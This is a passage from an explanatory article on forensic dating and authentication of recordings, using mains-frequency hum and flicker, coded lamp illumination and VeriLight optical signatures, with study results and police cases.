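A high correlation is weaker evidence than it seems, because it can easily arise by chance. Each reading mostly repeats the one before, so 74 readings contain far fewer than 74 independent pieces of evidence. A slow rise followed by a slow fall will resemble many others. Analysts have therefore usually asked for ten to fifteen minutes of recording.

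Garg and colleagues found a way to use fewer readings. They subtracted $a$ times the previous reading from each reading, which leaves only the random pushes $v_n$, and compared those. By their formulas, with $a = 0.9$ and 32 readings, the subtraction reduces the standard deviation of correlations with unrelated parts of the log from about 0.5 to about 0.18.

They tested this on 25 hours of audio, cut into short clips and compared with a log they had made at the same time. With 256-second clips and a threshold that let 5% of wrong times pass, the share of correct times that passed rose from 90% to 97%. With 512-second clips and a threshold that let 1% of wrong times pass, it rose from 90% to 98%.

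These figures apply to checking a claimed time. Finding an unknown time is harder. A day has 5,400 starting points at 16-second steps, so if 1% pass by chance, the analyst gets 54 false matches. She would take the highest peak rather than everything above the threshold, but a longer log still creates more opportunities for a false match. Heaton recommends first narrowing the search to a particular day or week if other evidence allows it.

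### How often it works

Wyton and Rehman's October 2026 preprint has the most recent figures. It comes from Wyton's master's dissertation at Southampton Solent University, and some of the tests are small.

For sound, they used a public collection of recordings that comes with a 24-hour log of the grid. The frame-by-frame method described above gave a usable trace for only 10% of the recordings. They then switched to a method that follows the phase of the hum continuously and calculates the frequency from how fast the phase advances, which raised the share to 38%.

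The match score separated true claimed times from false ones perfectly on the recordings with a usable trace. Wyton and Rehman report an *area under the curve* (AUC) of 1.0 for these recordings and 0.774 for all 40. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen genuine case scores higher than a randomly chosen false one, so guessing gives 0.5. If the percentages refer to the same 40 recordings, the number of usable traces rose from 4 to about 15, and the perfect score comes from only those 15 or so.

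The program could also find an unknown recording time to within about a second. It had to search only a 24-hour log, so this result is weak evidence of how well it would do with a year-long one.

In another test, the program checked whether each of 91 genuine recordings matched the grid it was supposed to come from, and it wrongly rejected none. It did not check when the recordings were made. Even for this narrower question, 91 recordings are too few to rule out a true error rate of up to about 3%.

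There is less evidence for dating video this way than for dating sound. Wyton and Rehman matched the flicker in a real scene to its grid log. They also compared the flicker with the hum on the same recording's soundtrack and found a correlation of 0.80. The second comparison needs no grid log and can show that picture and sound belong together, but not when they were recorded.

### Mistaking the frame rate for the grid

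Wyton and Rehman's companion paper, *Frame Rate, Not the Grid* (2026), shows why a short clip shot at the usual camera settings can't reliably reveal whether the lamps ran at 50 or 60 Hz. If it could, we could at least distinguish a British warehouse from an American one without the log.

Automatic exposure and video compression make small changes in brightness from one frame to the next. These changes repeat at the frame rate, producing false lines in the spectrum at every multiple of it. The fourth multiple is 100 Hz at 25 frames per second and 120 Hz at 30, which are the frequencies at which lights flicker on 50 Hz and 60 Hz grids.

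| Pictures per second | Multiple near the flicker | Grid it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| 23.976 or 24 | 5th, about 120 Hz | 60 Hz |
| 25 | 4th, 100 Hz | 50 Hz |
| 29.97 or 30 | 4th, about 120 Hz | 60 Hz |
| 50 | 2nd, 100 Hz | 50 Hz |
| 23, 27 or 45 | none | no false reading |

The two researchers collected 1,072 clips, some real and some computer-generated, and studied 362 of them closely. In all 346 clips at the rates in the first four rows, the apparent grid agreed with the frame rate. Even generated clips, which contain no real lamp light, produced a confident result.

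In their test with synthetic flicker, however, they added a genuine grid signal to a clip and changed only the frame rate, and most runs gave the right grid at every rate. The false answers appeared when there was no grid signal. So a clear flicker can apparently outweigh the false line, but an analyst with a single clip doesn't know whether it contains a clear flicker or none. Video cameras sold in 50 Hz countries have traditionally run at 25 pictures a second and those in 60 Hz countries at about 30, so a reading based on the false line will often happen to be right.

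Wyton and Rehman recommend stating the frame rate alongside any such reading, or giving no reading at the affected rates. They also trained a detector that caught all 40 false lines in a synthetic test, but they concede that in a single real clip, a faint flicker still can't be distinguished from a false line without outside reference data. Another clue is that the false line follows the camera's clock, while the real flicker drifts with the grid. If the inspector can choose the warehouse camera's settings, she can avoid most of the difficulty by recording at 27 frames a second.

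### The Metropolitan Police recordings

The forensic method is based on research by Catalin Grigoras, a Romanian audio specialist. The Metropolitan Police in London began logging the hum continuously around 2005, with a new value every one and a half seconds, and checked that the drift he had studied in eastern Europe was equally usable on the British grid. Alan Cooper, who led the project, told The Register that digital recorders had made the method possible, because cassettes and VHS tapes didn't keep time accurately enough.

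By June 2010 the police had used this method in around five cases. In one, a murder trial, the defence suggested that a witness had fabricated a voice recording to incriminate the accused. A spliced recording would match the log at more than one time, but this one didn't, and the prosecution could show that it was authentic. The police declined to name the murderer, so outsiders can't easily check the account.

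The better documented case is from 2012. Undercover officers had recorded an arms deal in south London, and the defence claimed that the police had edited several recordings together. Cooper gave evidence about the mains frequency in court for the first time. The BBC reported that he had found good traces of it in the recordings, that these matched the log at the claimed dates and times, and that there was no sign of tampering. That October, Croydon Crown Court jailed three men for a total of 33 years.

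The analysis may have been somewhat less crucial to the trial than the BBC says. Heart's *Three Jailed For Supplying Guns* (2012) doesn't mention it and reports that two of the men had pleaded guilty to conspiracy to supply ammunition. The police had also seized six firearms. The accounts of how well the method performed come mostly from the specialists who carried it out and don't give an error rate. Heaton looked for other practical uses ten years later and found none.

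### Which grid, and where on it

Matching a trace against the logs of several grids can show which grid a recording came from. For example, if a suspect's alibi is a recording he says he made abroad, but its hum matches the British log, he probably made it in Britain (University of York, 2022).

Finding where on a grid a recording was made is harder, because the drift is nearly the same everywhere. It differs slightly from place to place because a local change in load affects the area around it first, and large disturbances take time to spread, crossing the eastern American grid at about 500 miles a second. *Spatio-temporal complexity of power-grid frequency fluctuations* (Rydin Gorjão, Schäfer and colleagues, 2021) found that fluctuations lasting less than about two seconds also differ between places in the Nordic grid. Frames of 16 seconds work well for dating a recording, but they average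 these differences out.

Garg, Hajj-Ahmad and Wu (2021), in *Feasibility Study on Intra-Grid Location Estimation Using Power ENF Signals*, tested whether small differences in mains frequency could indicate location within a single grid. They recorded the supply from sockets in College Park, Princeton and Atlanta for ten hours and estimated its frequency every second. From each reading they subtracted the average of that reading and its two neighbours, which removed the slow drift that all three cities shared. The remaining fluctuations were more similar between cities that were closer together.

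Using 15-minute stretches, the researchers could estimate the distance from Princeton to Atlanta with an average error of about 24 miles. This was a favourable case because the three cities lie almost on a straight line and the other two distances were used to set the scale. For a more general test, the researchers added Champaign and Raleigh. If an unknown recording resembles the one from College Park more than the one from Atlanta, it probably comes from the College Park side of the line midway between them. Each further pair of cities narrows the possible region. The final region was still large because there were only four known cities to compare with.

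All of this work used clean signals from power sockets. Garg and colleagues calculated how much noise the method could tolerate and concluded that present techniques can't extract the fine detail well enough from sound or video. Even with an error of only 24 miles, the inspector couldn't tell the right warehouse from one across town.

### Who keeps a log

The method can date a past recording only if somebody logged the right grid at the right time. Power companies generally keep such records, but they don't all publish them. Great Britain's grid operator publishes second-by-second values, and there are public records for continental Europe. Wyton and Rehman report that access to American records is restricted and that China publishes none. The United States also needs more than one log because it has more than one grid (The Register, *Police use 24/7 power grid recordings to spot doctored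 audio*, 2012).

Researchers have filled some of the gaps in grid frequency records. The *Database of Power Grid Frequency Measurements* contains 428 days of recordings from 2017 to 2020, including a month recorded simultaneously at four places on the continental European grid. *Open data base analysis of scaling and spatio-temporal properties of power grid frequencies* (Rydin Gorjão, Jumar and colleagues, 2020) analyses open measurements from 17 locations on 12 separate grids across three continents. But the 428 days are spread over many grids, so most dates on most of them remain uncovered.

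Anyone can log the grid's frequency by connecting an audio recorder to a wall socket through a small transformer and a voltage divider. An inspector who expects a dispute in a country without public frequency records could have a log running within a day, but it could not date footage recorded before it started.

### When there is no usable trace

Several things can prevent a match, even if the recording is genuine:

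- The recorder was too far from mains power, or professional equipment removed the hum.
- Speech or other noise covers the harmonics that the recorder kept.
- The camera filmed outdoors or in dim light, or under lamps whose electronics smooth out the flicker.
- The camera took fewer than about 20 pictures a second, or its frame rate puts a false line on top of the flicker.
- A sharing platform compressed the file so heavily that it weakened the trace.
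- The recording is on an old analogue tape whose speed wasn't steady.
- The clip is too short, or nobody logged that grid at the time.

Because these conditions are common, a missing trace is poor evidence of forgery. Wyton and Rehman treat it as uninformative. If they counted it as a sign of forgery, they would have to suspect about six recordings in ten, by their figures.

A program may also report a match when the recording contains no hum, since some stretch of the log always has the highest correlation. Heaton suggests checking the extracted frequencies before trusting the result. A real hum gives a pronounced peak in each frame, and its frequency changes slowly, so shallow peaks or sudden jumps suggest that the program matched noise.

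## What a matching mains trace does and does not establish

Suppose the flicker in the warehouse video matches the grid's log for Tuesday afternoon. If nobody has altered the file, the camera was recording that afternoon somewhere on that grid. The inspector still doesn't know whether it was filming the door itself or a screen showing the door.

### A nonce in every wall socket

The drift in mains frequency works as a nonce because nobody can know it in advance. It isn't secret, though, since anyone on the grid can measure it from a wall socket as it happens, and anyone with a log can look it up afterwards.

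This makes a mains trace good at exposing old footage. If the owner passes off last month's video as Tuesday's, its flicker carries last month's drift. But if he stages a scene on Tuesday afternoon under the warehouse's own lamps, the flicker carries that afternoon's drift and the trace matches.

A match only links the recording's mains trace to a past period. Once Tuesday's log exists, a forger can add Tuesday's drift to a file he makes in November. To show that the file already existed on Tuesday, the inspector needs a timestamp or a signature from a camera whose clock she trusts.

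It also matters how the trace got into the recording. Hum can enter a camera's circuits through its power cable, in which case the camera would record it even with the lens cap on. Such hum has no more connection with the scene than the time token in Apple's metadata. Flicker is somewhat better evidence because it has to come through the lens, but a camera filming a replay on a screen can also pick up flicker from a lamp shining on that screen.

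### How far ahead a forger could predict the drift

If the owner could predict the drift, he could prepare a false recording with the right trace in advance. The drift model from the previous section is a sampled version of an *Ornstein-Uhlenbeck process*, in which random pushes drive a quantity away from its average while a steady pull brings it back:

$$dX_t = -\theta X_t\,dt + \sigma\,dW_t$$

Here $X_t$ is the deviation from 50 Hz, $\theta$ is the strength of the pull, $\sigma$ sets the size of the random pushes and $dW_t$ is the push itself. If the deviation is $X_0$ now, the best forecast for a time $\tau$ later is $X_0e^{-\theta\tau}$. The forecast's typical error is

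$$s\sqrt{1-e^{-2\theta\tau}}$$

where $s$ is the standard deviation of the frequency over the long run.

Kraljic (2021), in *Towards Realistic Statistical Models of the Grid Frequency*, used British data from 2014 to 2020 and found that $1/\theta$ was about 5.5 minutes and $s$ about 64 millihertz (mHz), or thousandths of a hertz. With those values the formulas give:

| Minutes ahead | Share of today's deviation left | Typical forecast error |
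|---|---|---|
| 1 | 83% | 35 mHz |
| 5 | 40% | 59 mHz |
| 10 | 16% | 63 mHz |
| 15 | 7% | 64 mHz |

After ten minutes the forecast is hardly better than assuming exactly 50 Hz.

More elaborate forecasts don't predict much further ahead. Kruse, Schäfer and Witthaut (2020), in *Predictability of Power Grid Frequency*, took the past hour's frequency, searched two years of records for similar hours at the same time of day, and averaged the frequencies that followed. They compared this forecast with the average pattern for that time of day. On the British and continental grids, the forecast's advantage was mostly gone after 15 to 30 minutes. On the Nordic grid it faded more slowly.

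Electricity trading makes prediction even harder. Power stations change their output at fixed trading times, especially on the hour, which makes the frequency jump. Kruse and colleagues found that a forecast made at five minutes to the hour was about as accurate for the hour itself as one made 55 minutes earlier.

The simple model misses some regularities. Kraljic found that beyond about 15 minutes the correlation fades much more slowly than the model predicts, so a deviation can persist for hours. *Stochastic Modeling of Power-Grid Frequency Fluctuations in Low-Inertia Systems* (2026) also reports simulations that reproduce the fast early decay but underestimate the correlation at lags of 20 minutes to two hours. These regularities probably help a forger very little, because knowing that the frequency will tend to be high this afternoon doesn't give him its second-by-second movements, and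 the matching calculation subtracts the average anyway.

The trading jumps are a bigger concern for the analyst. They recur at the same times each day, so a short clip that crosses the hour mark may resemble clips from other days.

### How much ten minutes can identify

The same model gives a rough estimate of how much identifying information a trace contains. Each bit halves the number of possible times, so identifying one second in a day takes about 16 bits, and one second in a year takes about 25.

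Assume that Kraljic's British values hold, that the analyst takes 37 separate 16-second readings in ten minutes, and that the reading errors are random and independent. Over 16 seconds the model adds an unpredictable change of about $q = 19$ mHz. If the typical reading error is $\varepsilon$, each reading contributes at least

$$\frac{1}{2}\log_2\left(1+\frac{q^2}{\varepsilon^2}\right)$$

bits. With an error of 5 mHz, that is 2 bits a reading and 74 bits in total, far more than the analyst needs. With an error of 20 mHz the total is only 18 bits. That is just about enough to find the right second in a known day, but in a whole year it would leave more than a hundred candidates.

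Both totals are probably too high, because the model lets the frequency change more abruptly than heavy generators allow. Its typical change in one second is 5 mHz, whereas Heaton says the British frequency rarely moves by much more than 1 mHz. If the unpredictable change over 16 seconds is half as large as in the model, the totals drop to about 42 and 6 bits.

The projector in the earlier example put 20 bits on the door at once, while a clean mains trace takes a few minutes to provide as many. The mains signal is also a public nonce, so it doesn't hinder a forger who can measure it while he works.

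### Generated video flickers too

Wyton and Rehman initially expected AI-generated video to have no mains flicker, so its absence would expose a fake. They tested this on real clips and on output from six video generators (Sora, Veo 3, Kling, HunyuanVideo, StepVideo and CogVideo). A measurable line near 100 or 120 Hz appeared in 804 clips. Wyton and Rehman report that the strength of this line separated real from generated video with an AUC of 0.51 (95% confidence interval 0.47 to 0.55), where 0.5 is guessing.

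Wyton and Rehman also examined two AI recreations of a real scene from a 50 Hz country. Both flickered at 60 Hz, which the researchers take as a sign that neither carried a live grid signal. That is surely right, but a fake won't always show the wrong frequency. The frequency of the false mains signal depends on the frame rate, and all 100 clips from StepVideo, which generates 25 frames per second, seemed to come from a 50 Hz grid.

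An analyst therefore has to compare the drift in the recording's mains frequency with an independent log of the grid's frequency. A generative model doesn't measure the grid, so a false mains line in its output should not follow the logged fluctuations. Even a match would not rule out generated content, though, because someone could have filmed it from a screen in a room with mains lighting.

### Altered traces

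In 2012 Chuang and colleagues showed that someone can alter the mains trace in an audio recording without audibly damaging it. The change affects only a narrow band of frequencies, so an analyst can check whether that band fits naturally with the sound on either side of it. She can also check whether the harmonics drift in proportion, as they should, and whether they match any flicker in the picture. These tests may not remain reliable, because forgers can adapt to them. Chuang and colleagues analyse this contest between forger and analyst as a game.

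If the camera signs the recording at capture, examiners don't have to detect a mains trace added later, because any edit invalidates the signature. An owner who wants a false trace then has to feed it to the camera as sound or light during recording, and the camera may also pick up the building's own hum and flicker.

### A replay can leave two hums

If the owner plays last week's sound through a loudspeaker beside the warehouse microphone, the new recording will contain last week's hum from the loudspeaker and today's hum from the building's wiring.

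Su, Garg and colleagues (2013) studied this situation in *ENF Analysis on Recaptured Audio Recordings*. They made a recording in an office, played it through a loudspeaker in a chamber that absorbs echoes, and recorded it again. The second recording still contained the office's hum at 240 Hz, which disappeared when they switched off the loudspeaker. They found another probable example in a digitised tape of a 1962 White House conversation, which has two lines near 240 Hz. The one near 239 Hz stops when the original recording does.

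Filters can separate two hums at clearly different frequencies. More often the hums overlap in frequency, and ordinary methods extract only the stronger one. In a simulation by Su and colleagues, the extracted trace had a correlation of 0.6 to 0.7 with the stronger hum when the other was much weaker, but below 0.3 when the two were almost equally strong. A replay with two hums of similar strength could therefore look like a recording with no usable trace.

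Their method for recovering both hums has three steps:

1. Extract the stronger trace and find its time in the log.
2. Take a recording of the mains voltage from that time and subtract it from the sound, scaled so that the remainder resembles the stronger trace as little as possible.
3. Extract a second trace from the remainder and find its time.

A replay should give two good matches at different times, whereas an original recording should give nearly the same time twice or a poor second match. In one trial, the first trace matched the original recording session with a correlation of 0.62. After the subtraction, the second trace matched the re-recording session with a correlation of 0.68.

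The researchers then tested 8.5 hours of original recordings and 16 hours of re-recordings. With 30-minute clips, they detected 95% of the re-recordings and raised no false alarms. Clips of 10 or 20 minutes gave worse results.

This evidence is encouraging but limited. If the clips didn't overlap, only about 17 were original, too few to rule out an underlying false-alarm rate as high as about 16%. All the re-recording took place in the chamber, which is much quieter than a warehouse. The subtraction also requires a recording of the mains voltage, but grid operators usually publish only a list of frequencies.

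A second, older hum can have an innocent explanation, such as a guard's radio playing a recorded programme. The inspector should check whether it belongs to the sounds that matter or to something in the background. Finding only today's hum doesn't rule out a replay, because the old recording may never have had a usable trace.

### Comparing a surveillance camera with the socket

An intruder can also take control of a camera over the network and replace the live picture and sound with an earlier recording of an empty room. In *Detecting Malicious False Frame Injection Attacks on Surveillance Systems at the Edge*, Nagothu, Chen and colleagues (2019) built a system that uses the mains trace to detect this as it happens.

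A small computer records the camera's sound and the supply from a wall socket. It extracts the frequency from both and, every five seconds, calculates their correlation over the most recent stretch of the recordings. If the correlation falls below 0.8, the system treats the footage as suspect.

The researchers tried stretches of different lengths. Ten seconds gave too many false alarms. The correlation became steady at about 25 to 30 seconds, and 60 seconds separated normal from replayed footage even more clearly. When they started a replay 300 seconds into a recording, the camera's trace visibly diverged from the socket's. The correlation also dropped when they repeated the test with an inexpensive Foscam surveillance camera. They present the results as graphs and don't give an overall detection or false-alarm rate.

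Half a minute is much shorter than the ten minutes or more that analysts usually want for dating a recording. But the system only has to check whether two signals agree now, which is easier than searching a log for an unknown time. The hum in these recordings was also strongest at 300 Hz, the fifth harmonic of 60 Hz, where any drift is five times as large.

The system analyses only sound, so it would not detect an intruder who replaces the picture but leaves the live sound alone. Nagothu and colleagues chose sound because extracting the flicker of mains lighting from video took too much computing power for a small device, and because a camera often has no such lighting to film.

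A trustworthy sensor already prevents the warehouse owner from substituting a recording inside the camera, so he has to play it in front of the camera. Comparing the hum with the socket is less useful there, because the camera is still recording live and its power cable can supply the mains hum of that moment whatever is playing. If that hum is stronger than the old hum from the loudspeaker, the correlation may stay above 0.8 throughout. The inspector would then need to look for a second trace, and Su and colleagues' test works best with half an hour of sound.

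### Comparing a clip's sound with its light

Wyton and Rehman compared a clip's flicker with its hum and found a correlation of 0.80. This comparison is useful in countries that publish no grid records. It could also catch the intruder who replaces only the picture, because the flicker in the old footage, if usable, would not match the live hum.

Comparing a video's sound with its light can't reveal that both are old. If the owner submits a complete video from last month, the two will still match, and only an outside log can show that the video is from the wrong month. The figure of 0.80 comes from a single real scene, and slowly drifting traces can correlate by chance, so it is too early to say what threshold an analyst should use.

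| Footage | Sound and light agree? | Trace matches Tuesday's log? |
|---|---|---|
| Genuine, from Tuesday | yes | yes |
| Complete file from last month | yes | no |
| Last month's picture with Tuesday's sound | no | sound only |
| Scene staged on Tuesday on the same grid | yes | yes |

The table assumes clear traces in both sound and picture, which many recordings lack.

A relay from a second warehouse would also pass both comparisons if the two buildings are on the same grid. The delay on the video link won't show up, because Wyton and Rehman could place a recording only to within about a second, and the delay can be much shorter than that.

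## Putting a code into the light that falls on the scene

The inspector can't control the mains frequency, and the warehouse owner can read it from any socket. She has more control if she installs her own lamp and makes its brightness follow a code. *Noise-Coded Illumination For Forensic And Photometric Video Analysis* (Michael, Hao and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to do this with fluctuations so slight that people in the room rarely notice them. The method is called *noise-coded illumination* because the fluctuations look like ordinary camera noise to anyone without the code.

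The method was designed to expose editing after capture. At a press conference, the organisers control the lights but not the phones in the audience, so coding the light lets them mark every recording. The warehouse inspector is more concerned with what was in front of the lens, and the coded lamp helps with that too, though less than it does with editing.

### Recovering the lamp's light from one pixel

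Take a single pixel in a video of a motionless scene under one lamp. Its brightness at time $t$ is

$$y(t) = (l + c(t))\,r + n(t)$$

where $l$ is the lamp's average power, $c(t)$ is the small deviation that the code adds, $r$ is the fraction of the lamp's light that the scene sends to this pixel, and $n(t)$ is the camera's noise. The pixel therefore contains a steady part $lr$, a coded part $c(t)\,r$ and noise.

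To recover $r$, the analyst multiplies each frame's brightness by the code's value for that frame, adds up the products and divides by the sum of the squared code values:

$$\hat r = \frac{\sum_t c(t)\,y(t)}{\sum_t c(t)^2}$$

The code averages zero, so the steady light cancels out. The noise mostly cancels as well, because it has no connection with the code.

Suppose the code over four frames is +1, −1, −1, +1 and the pixel reads 103, 97, 98 and 102. The products of the code values and the readings add up to 10, and the squares of the code values add up to 4, so $\hat r$ is 10/4, or 2.5. If the analyst mistakenly uses another stretch of the code, +1, +1, −1, −1, the products add up to 0, so $\hat r$ is 0. A real analysis uses hundreds of frames, which makes a chance match much less likely.

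Daylight and ordinary ceiling lights drop out along with the steady part. If there are several coded lamps, each needs a code uncorrelated with the others so that the analyst can recover each lamp's light separately.

### Code images and alignment matrices

Repeating the calculation for every pixel gives a *code image*, a picture of the scene as it would look lit only by the coded lamp. Apart from an overall scale factor, this is the picture $L$ from the earlier formula for the flashing lamp at the warehouse door.

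Anything pasted into the video afterwards usually lacks the code and comes out black in the code image. Michael and colleagues filmed a talk in a lecture hall, then altered the slide and used a generative model to add a surveillance camera to the back wall. The fake content did not appear to reflect any coded light. Shadows can also reveal an edit. In a conference room, an ordinary ceiling light nearly hid the shadow of a person's head, but it was clear in the code image. A stuffed animal that the researchers had edited onto the table cast no such shadow.

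Genuine footage can also have dark patches in the code image, because black objects reflect little light, some surfaces are in the lamp's shadow, and overexposed pixels can't register a small change. The analyst therefore has to look for surfaces that are dark in the code image but seem well lit by the lamp in the ordinary picture.

An *alignment matrix* shows whether somebody has changed the video's timing. The analyst reduces each frame to its average brightness and compares every short stretch of the video with every stretch of the code. The results form a grid with video time along one side and code time along the other. An unedited video produces an unbroken diagonal line. A cut makes the line jump, and the size of the jump shows how much time is missing. Slowing the video changes the line's slope.

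The researchers spliced footage from an earlier sound check into a mock television interview so that the interviewee seemed to recommend using fake video for disinformation. The matrix showed that the answers had been recorded before the questions.

### Choosing the code

The code uses frequencies from 2 to 9 Hz. A camera taking 24 pictures a second can't reliably register anything faster than 12 Hz, and very slow changes may trigger its automatic exposure.

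Within this band, the code is a sum of many frequencies with random phases and amplitudes. The amplitudes are smaller on average at the frequencies where people are most sensitive to flicker. With several lamps, a program divides the frequencies among them at random, so that no two lamps share one. A 15-second stretch has about 105 distinct frequencies between 2 and 9 Hz, which would give each of three lamps 35. The combined flicker has the same character however many lamps there are, so an outsider can't use it to tell how many codes there are.

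Michael and colleagues used a commercial LED light that costs less than 50 US dollars and reaches 28,000 lumens. Its dimming circuit smoothed out brightness changes faster than about 1 Hz, so they modified the circuit and connected a small microcontroller. Unmodified computer monitors and television screens also worked as coded lights.

### Finding half a grey level

The coded fluctuation can be weaker than the camera's noise. If $s$ is the code's typical strength in a pixel, $\sigma$ the typical noise, $w$ the number of frames and $M$ the number of neighbouring pixels averaged together, the relative error in the recovered light is

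$$\frac{\sigma}{s\sqrt{Mw}}$$

Suppose the code changes a pixel by 0.5 grey levels on a scale of 0 to 255, and the noise is 2 levels and independent from frame to frame. Over 450 frames, or 15 seconds at 30 frames a second, the relative error is $2/(0.5 \times \sqrt{450})$, about 0.19. Averaging over blocks of 10 by 10 pixels reduces it to 0.019 if the noise is also independent between pixels, but lowers the resolution of a high-definition picture to 192 by 108.

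A change of half a grey level survives even though the camera stores only whole levels, because noise keeps pushing the pixel back and forth between neighbouring levels. The pixel lands on the higher level slightly more often when the lamp is brighter.

Sunlight makes the code much harder to recover. If daylight makes the scene ten times as bright, the camera shortens its exposure, and the code shrinks to 0.05 levels while the noise stays roughly the same. The error is then 1.9 for one pixel and 0.19 for a block of 100. In Michael and colleagues' outdoor test, the ordinary alignment with the code failed. They still aligned the video and recovered a code image by giving more weight to the patches with the clearest signal, mostly those in shade or facing away from the sun.

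### What the trials covered

Michael and colleagues demonstrated the method in nine real scenes, including a lecture hall, a conference room, an interview, an outdoor scene and a public hackathon. At the hackathon, an audience of more than 100 did not notice the coded light. But people absorbed in an event are not looking for flicker, and the researchers concede that at worst the light resembles the subtle flicker of some fluorescent and LED lamps.

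The timing analysis works well on compressed video. It still found the right speed for a video slowed to 0.6 times its original speed after YouTube and Reddit had compressed it. Code images deteriorate sooner under compression, because each small area has to supply its own signal.

Movement is a harder problem. When somebody walks through the part of the scene that a pixel records, the pixel's brightness changes far more than the code would change it, and the amount of lamplight reaching the pixel changes too. Filtering out sudden jumps helps, but constant movement is still a limitation. This is a difficulty for the inspector, because the motionless door gives the cleanest code image but is also the easiest scene to fake.

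Multiplying a pixel's brightness by a constant is especially hard to detect, even in a still scene, because it changes the steady light and the code in the same proportion, as a different surface colour would. A forger could perhaps alter the number painted on a door this way, but he couldn't add an object that should cast a shadow.

### A screen, a print or an actor under the coded lamp

These trials don't cover scenes staged in front of a trustworthy camera, so what happens in that case has to be inferred from the model.

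Suppose the owner puts a screen in front of the warehouse camera and plays old footage of the shut door. The screen makes its own light, which doesn't follow today's code, so the door will be missing from the code image. The screen's surface will still reflect some of the lamp's light. If it reflects a tenth as much towards the camera as the door's paint would, it will look a tenth as bright as the door in the code image. In the earlier example, a single pixel with an error of 0.19 couldn't show this difference reliably, but a block of 100 pixels could. If the owner shot his footage under the same coded lamp last week, it contains last week's code, and an inspector who has kept her old codes could work out when he filmed it.

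The owner can do better by measuring the lamp and making the picture on the screen brighten and dim with it. Keeping the code secret doesn't prevent this, because the lamp reveals the code as it shines. The slow band also helps him. At 9 Hz, the fastest part of the code takes 0.11 seconds per cycle, so a screen that reacts in 0.02 seconds lags by less than a fifth of a cycle. The usual analysis would hide even that lag, because it shifts the code in time to find the best fit with the recording. The inspector should instead set the alignment from the camera's and lamp's clocks, and treat an unexplained lag as a warning.

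A life-size printed photograph of the door would be more convincing than an uncontrolled screen. Ink and paper reflect the lamp's light without delay, so the print appears in the code image and the alignment matrix is perfect. With a single lamp, the inspector might notice only that the shadows fall the wrong way.

Two lamps on opposite sides make a better test. On a real door, each lamp throws the handle's shadow in a different direction, so the two code images differ around the handle. On a print, the shadow is ink and stays where it is. If the print's reflectance is $\rho(x)$ and the light arriving from lamp $i$ is $s_i(x)$, the code images are

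$$r_1(x) = \rho(x)\,s_1(x), \qquad r_2(x) = \rho(x)\,s_2(x)$$

Dividing one by the other removes $\rho(x)$, and with it the whole printed door, leaving only a gradual change in brightness across a flat sheet. A real door should leave the outline of its handle, hinges and frame. The test is weaker for a steel door with few raised parts, and the owner could screw a real handle onto the print.

By then he has done much of the work of building a replica, and the lamp can't detect a replica or an actor dressed as a guard.

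### When to disclose the code

Most phone videos from a press conference are unsigned, and people may edit them months later. Anyone who knew the code could recover the code images from a genuine video and try to make a pasted object respond correctly to the coded light. Michael and colleagues argue that this would still be harder than ordinary forgery, because the forger would have to fake both the picture and the way each lamp lights it. But it is safer to keep the code secret for as long as unsigned recordings matter. Other people then have to trust whoever holds the code to check videos, and Michael and colleagues leave open how to manage access to the code.

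For the warehouse video, the inspector can disclose the code much sooner. Once the camera has signed the recording and the recording's hash is in a public log, knowing the code no longer helps the owner alter the recording, and others can use the code to repeat the inspector's analysis. To show that she didn't invent the code afterwards to suit her conclusion, she should publish a hash of the code before recording. She should also generate each day's code from a new random seed, because otherwise disclosing Tuesday's code could reveal Wednesday's.

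Anyone can compute a code derived from a public beacon using the published value and rule, so nobody has to disclose it. This suits a dispute in which neither side trusts the other's lamp. But, as with the projected patterns, the owner can compute the whole sequence as soon as the value appears, whereas he would have to measure a secret code as it arrives. A beacon code also does not protect unsigned videos, because a forger can look it up later.

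The inspector can combine the two by hashing a secret string together with each new beacon value and deriving the code from the result. The owner can't work out the code in advance without her secret. If she or a colleague leaks the secret to him, he still has to wait for the beacon. She publishes a hash of the secret beforehand, then publishes the secret once the log contains the recording's hash. Anyone can then check the code and see that it couldn't have existed before the beacon value.

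### Light that follows sound

In the same 2003 paper that describes the time brackets, Bennett proposed controlling a lamp with the sound in the room. He worried that a forger could replace the soundtrack of a police interview without changing the picture. A close-up of the speaker's lips gives only limited protection. Bennett points out that German studios dub American television programmes so skilfully that the actors seem to be speaking German.

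In his *audio-modulated illumination*, the lamp's brightness, colour or position follows the voices in the room, and other lights stay constant. He tried it with an incandescent lamp in the foreground. The speaker's voice made highlights and shadows come and go, while the parts lit by a window did not change. People in the interview can also see the light respond to their voices, which gives them some assurance as they speak.

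Bennett reports no measurements. The correlation method for coded lamps should work here too, with the loudness of the soundtrack in place of the code. If the soundtrack had been replaced, the resulting picture would be mostly blank. Long silences would be a weak point because the lamp would have no sound to follow.

As with hum and flicker, a match between sound and light doesn't show when the interview took place. Bennett's remedy is to leave a live radio broadcast playing in the room, so that the lamp responds to it as well as to the voices.

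He also suggests the technique for factories. A list of temperatures from different parts of a plant is easy to falsify, but it is harder to falsify if the temperatures also control the light in a video of the plant.

### VeriLight puts a description of the speaker on the wall

Schwartz, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Combating Falsification of Speech Videos with Live Optical Signatures (Extended Version)*, use light to protect a speaker's face and lip movements. Their system, VeriLight, comes mainly from Columbia University. It works in windows of 4.5 seconds:

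1. A camera near the speaker films one window.
2. Software describes the speaker's identity and facial movements and reduces each description to 150 bits.
3. The system adds a date, a window number and a *message authentication code*, a short checksum that nobody can compute without a secret key.
4. During the next window, a small projector displays the data as faint flicker on a wall, podium or curtain near the speaker.

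Anyone filming the speech records the flicker too. To check a video later, a program reads the data from the wall, verifies the checksum and compares the description with the face in the picture.

An ordinary cryptographic hash wouldn't work for the description, because two cameras never record a face identically. VeriLight uses *locality-sensitive hashing*, which gives similar inputs similar hashes. If two sets of facial movements have a correlation of $R$, the share of hash bits that differ is on average

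$$\frac{\arccos R}{180^\circ}$$

A correlation of 0.95 corresponds to an angle of about 18 degrees, so about 15 of the 150 bits differ, compared with about 75 for unrelated movements. The verifier accepts the video if fewer bits differ than a set threshold.

Schwartz and colleagues recorded 20 people reading aloud on four cameras, which gave 474 videos with 257 minutes of speech. From these they made 1,883 deepfakes with altered facial movements and 473 with a different face. VeriLight detected every fake that it could check and achieved an AUC of at least 0.99 for each of the five deepfake programs. Nearly all its mistakes were genuine videos that it flagged as fake because of face-tracking errors. It couldn't find the light signal in 36 of 2,400 videos, all from one participant's session.

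Short alterations are harder to detect. The AUC was at least 0.90 when a forger changed 30% or more of a window (30% is about 1.35 seconds), but only 0.72 for changes of 10 to 20%, which are still long enough to replace a word.

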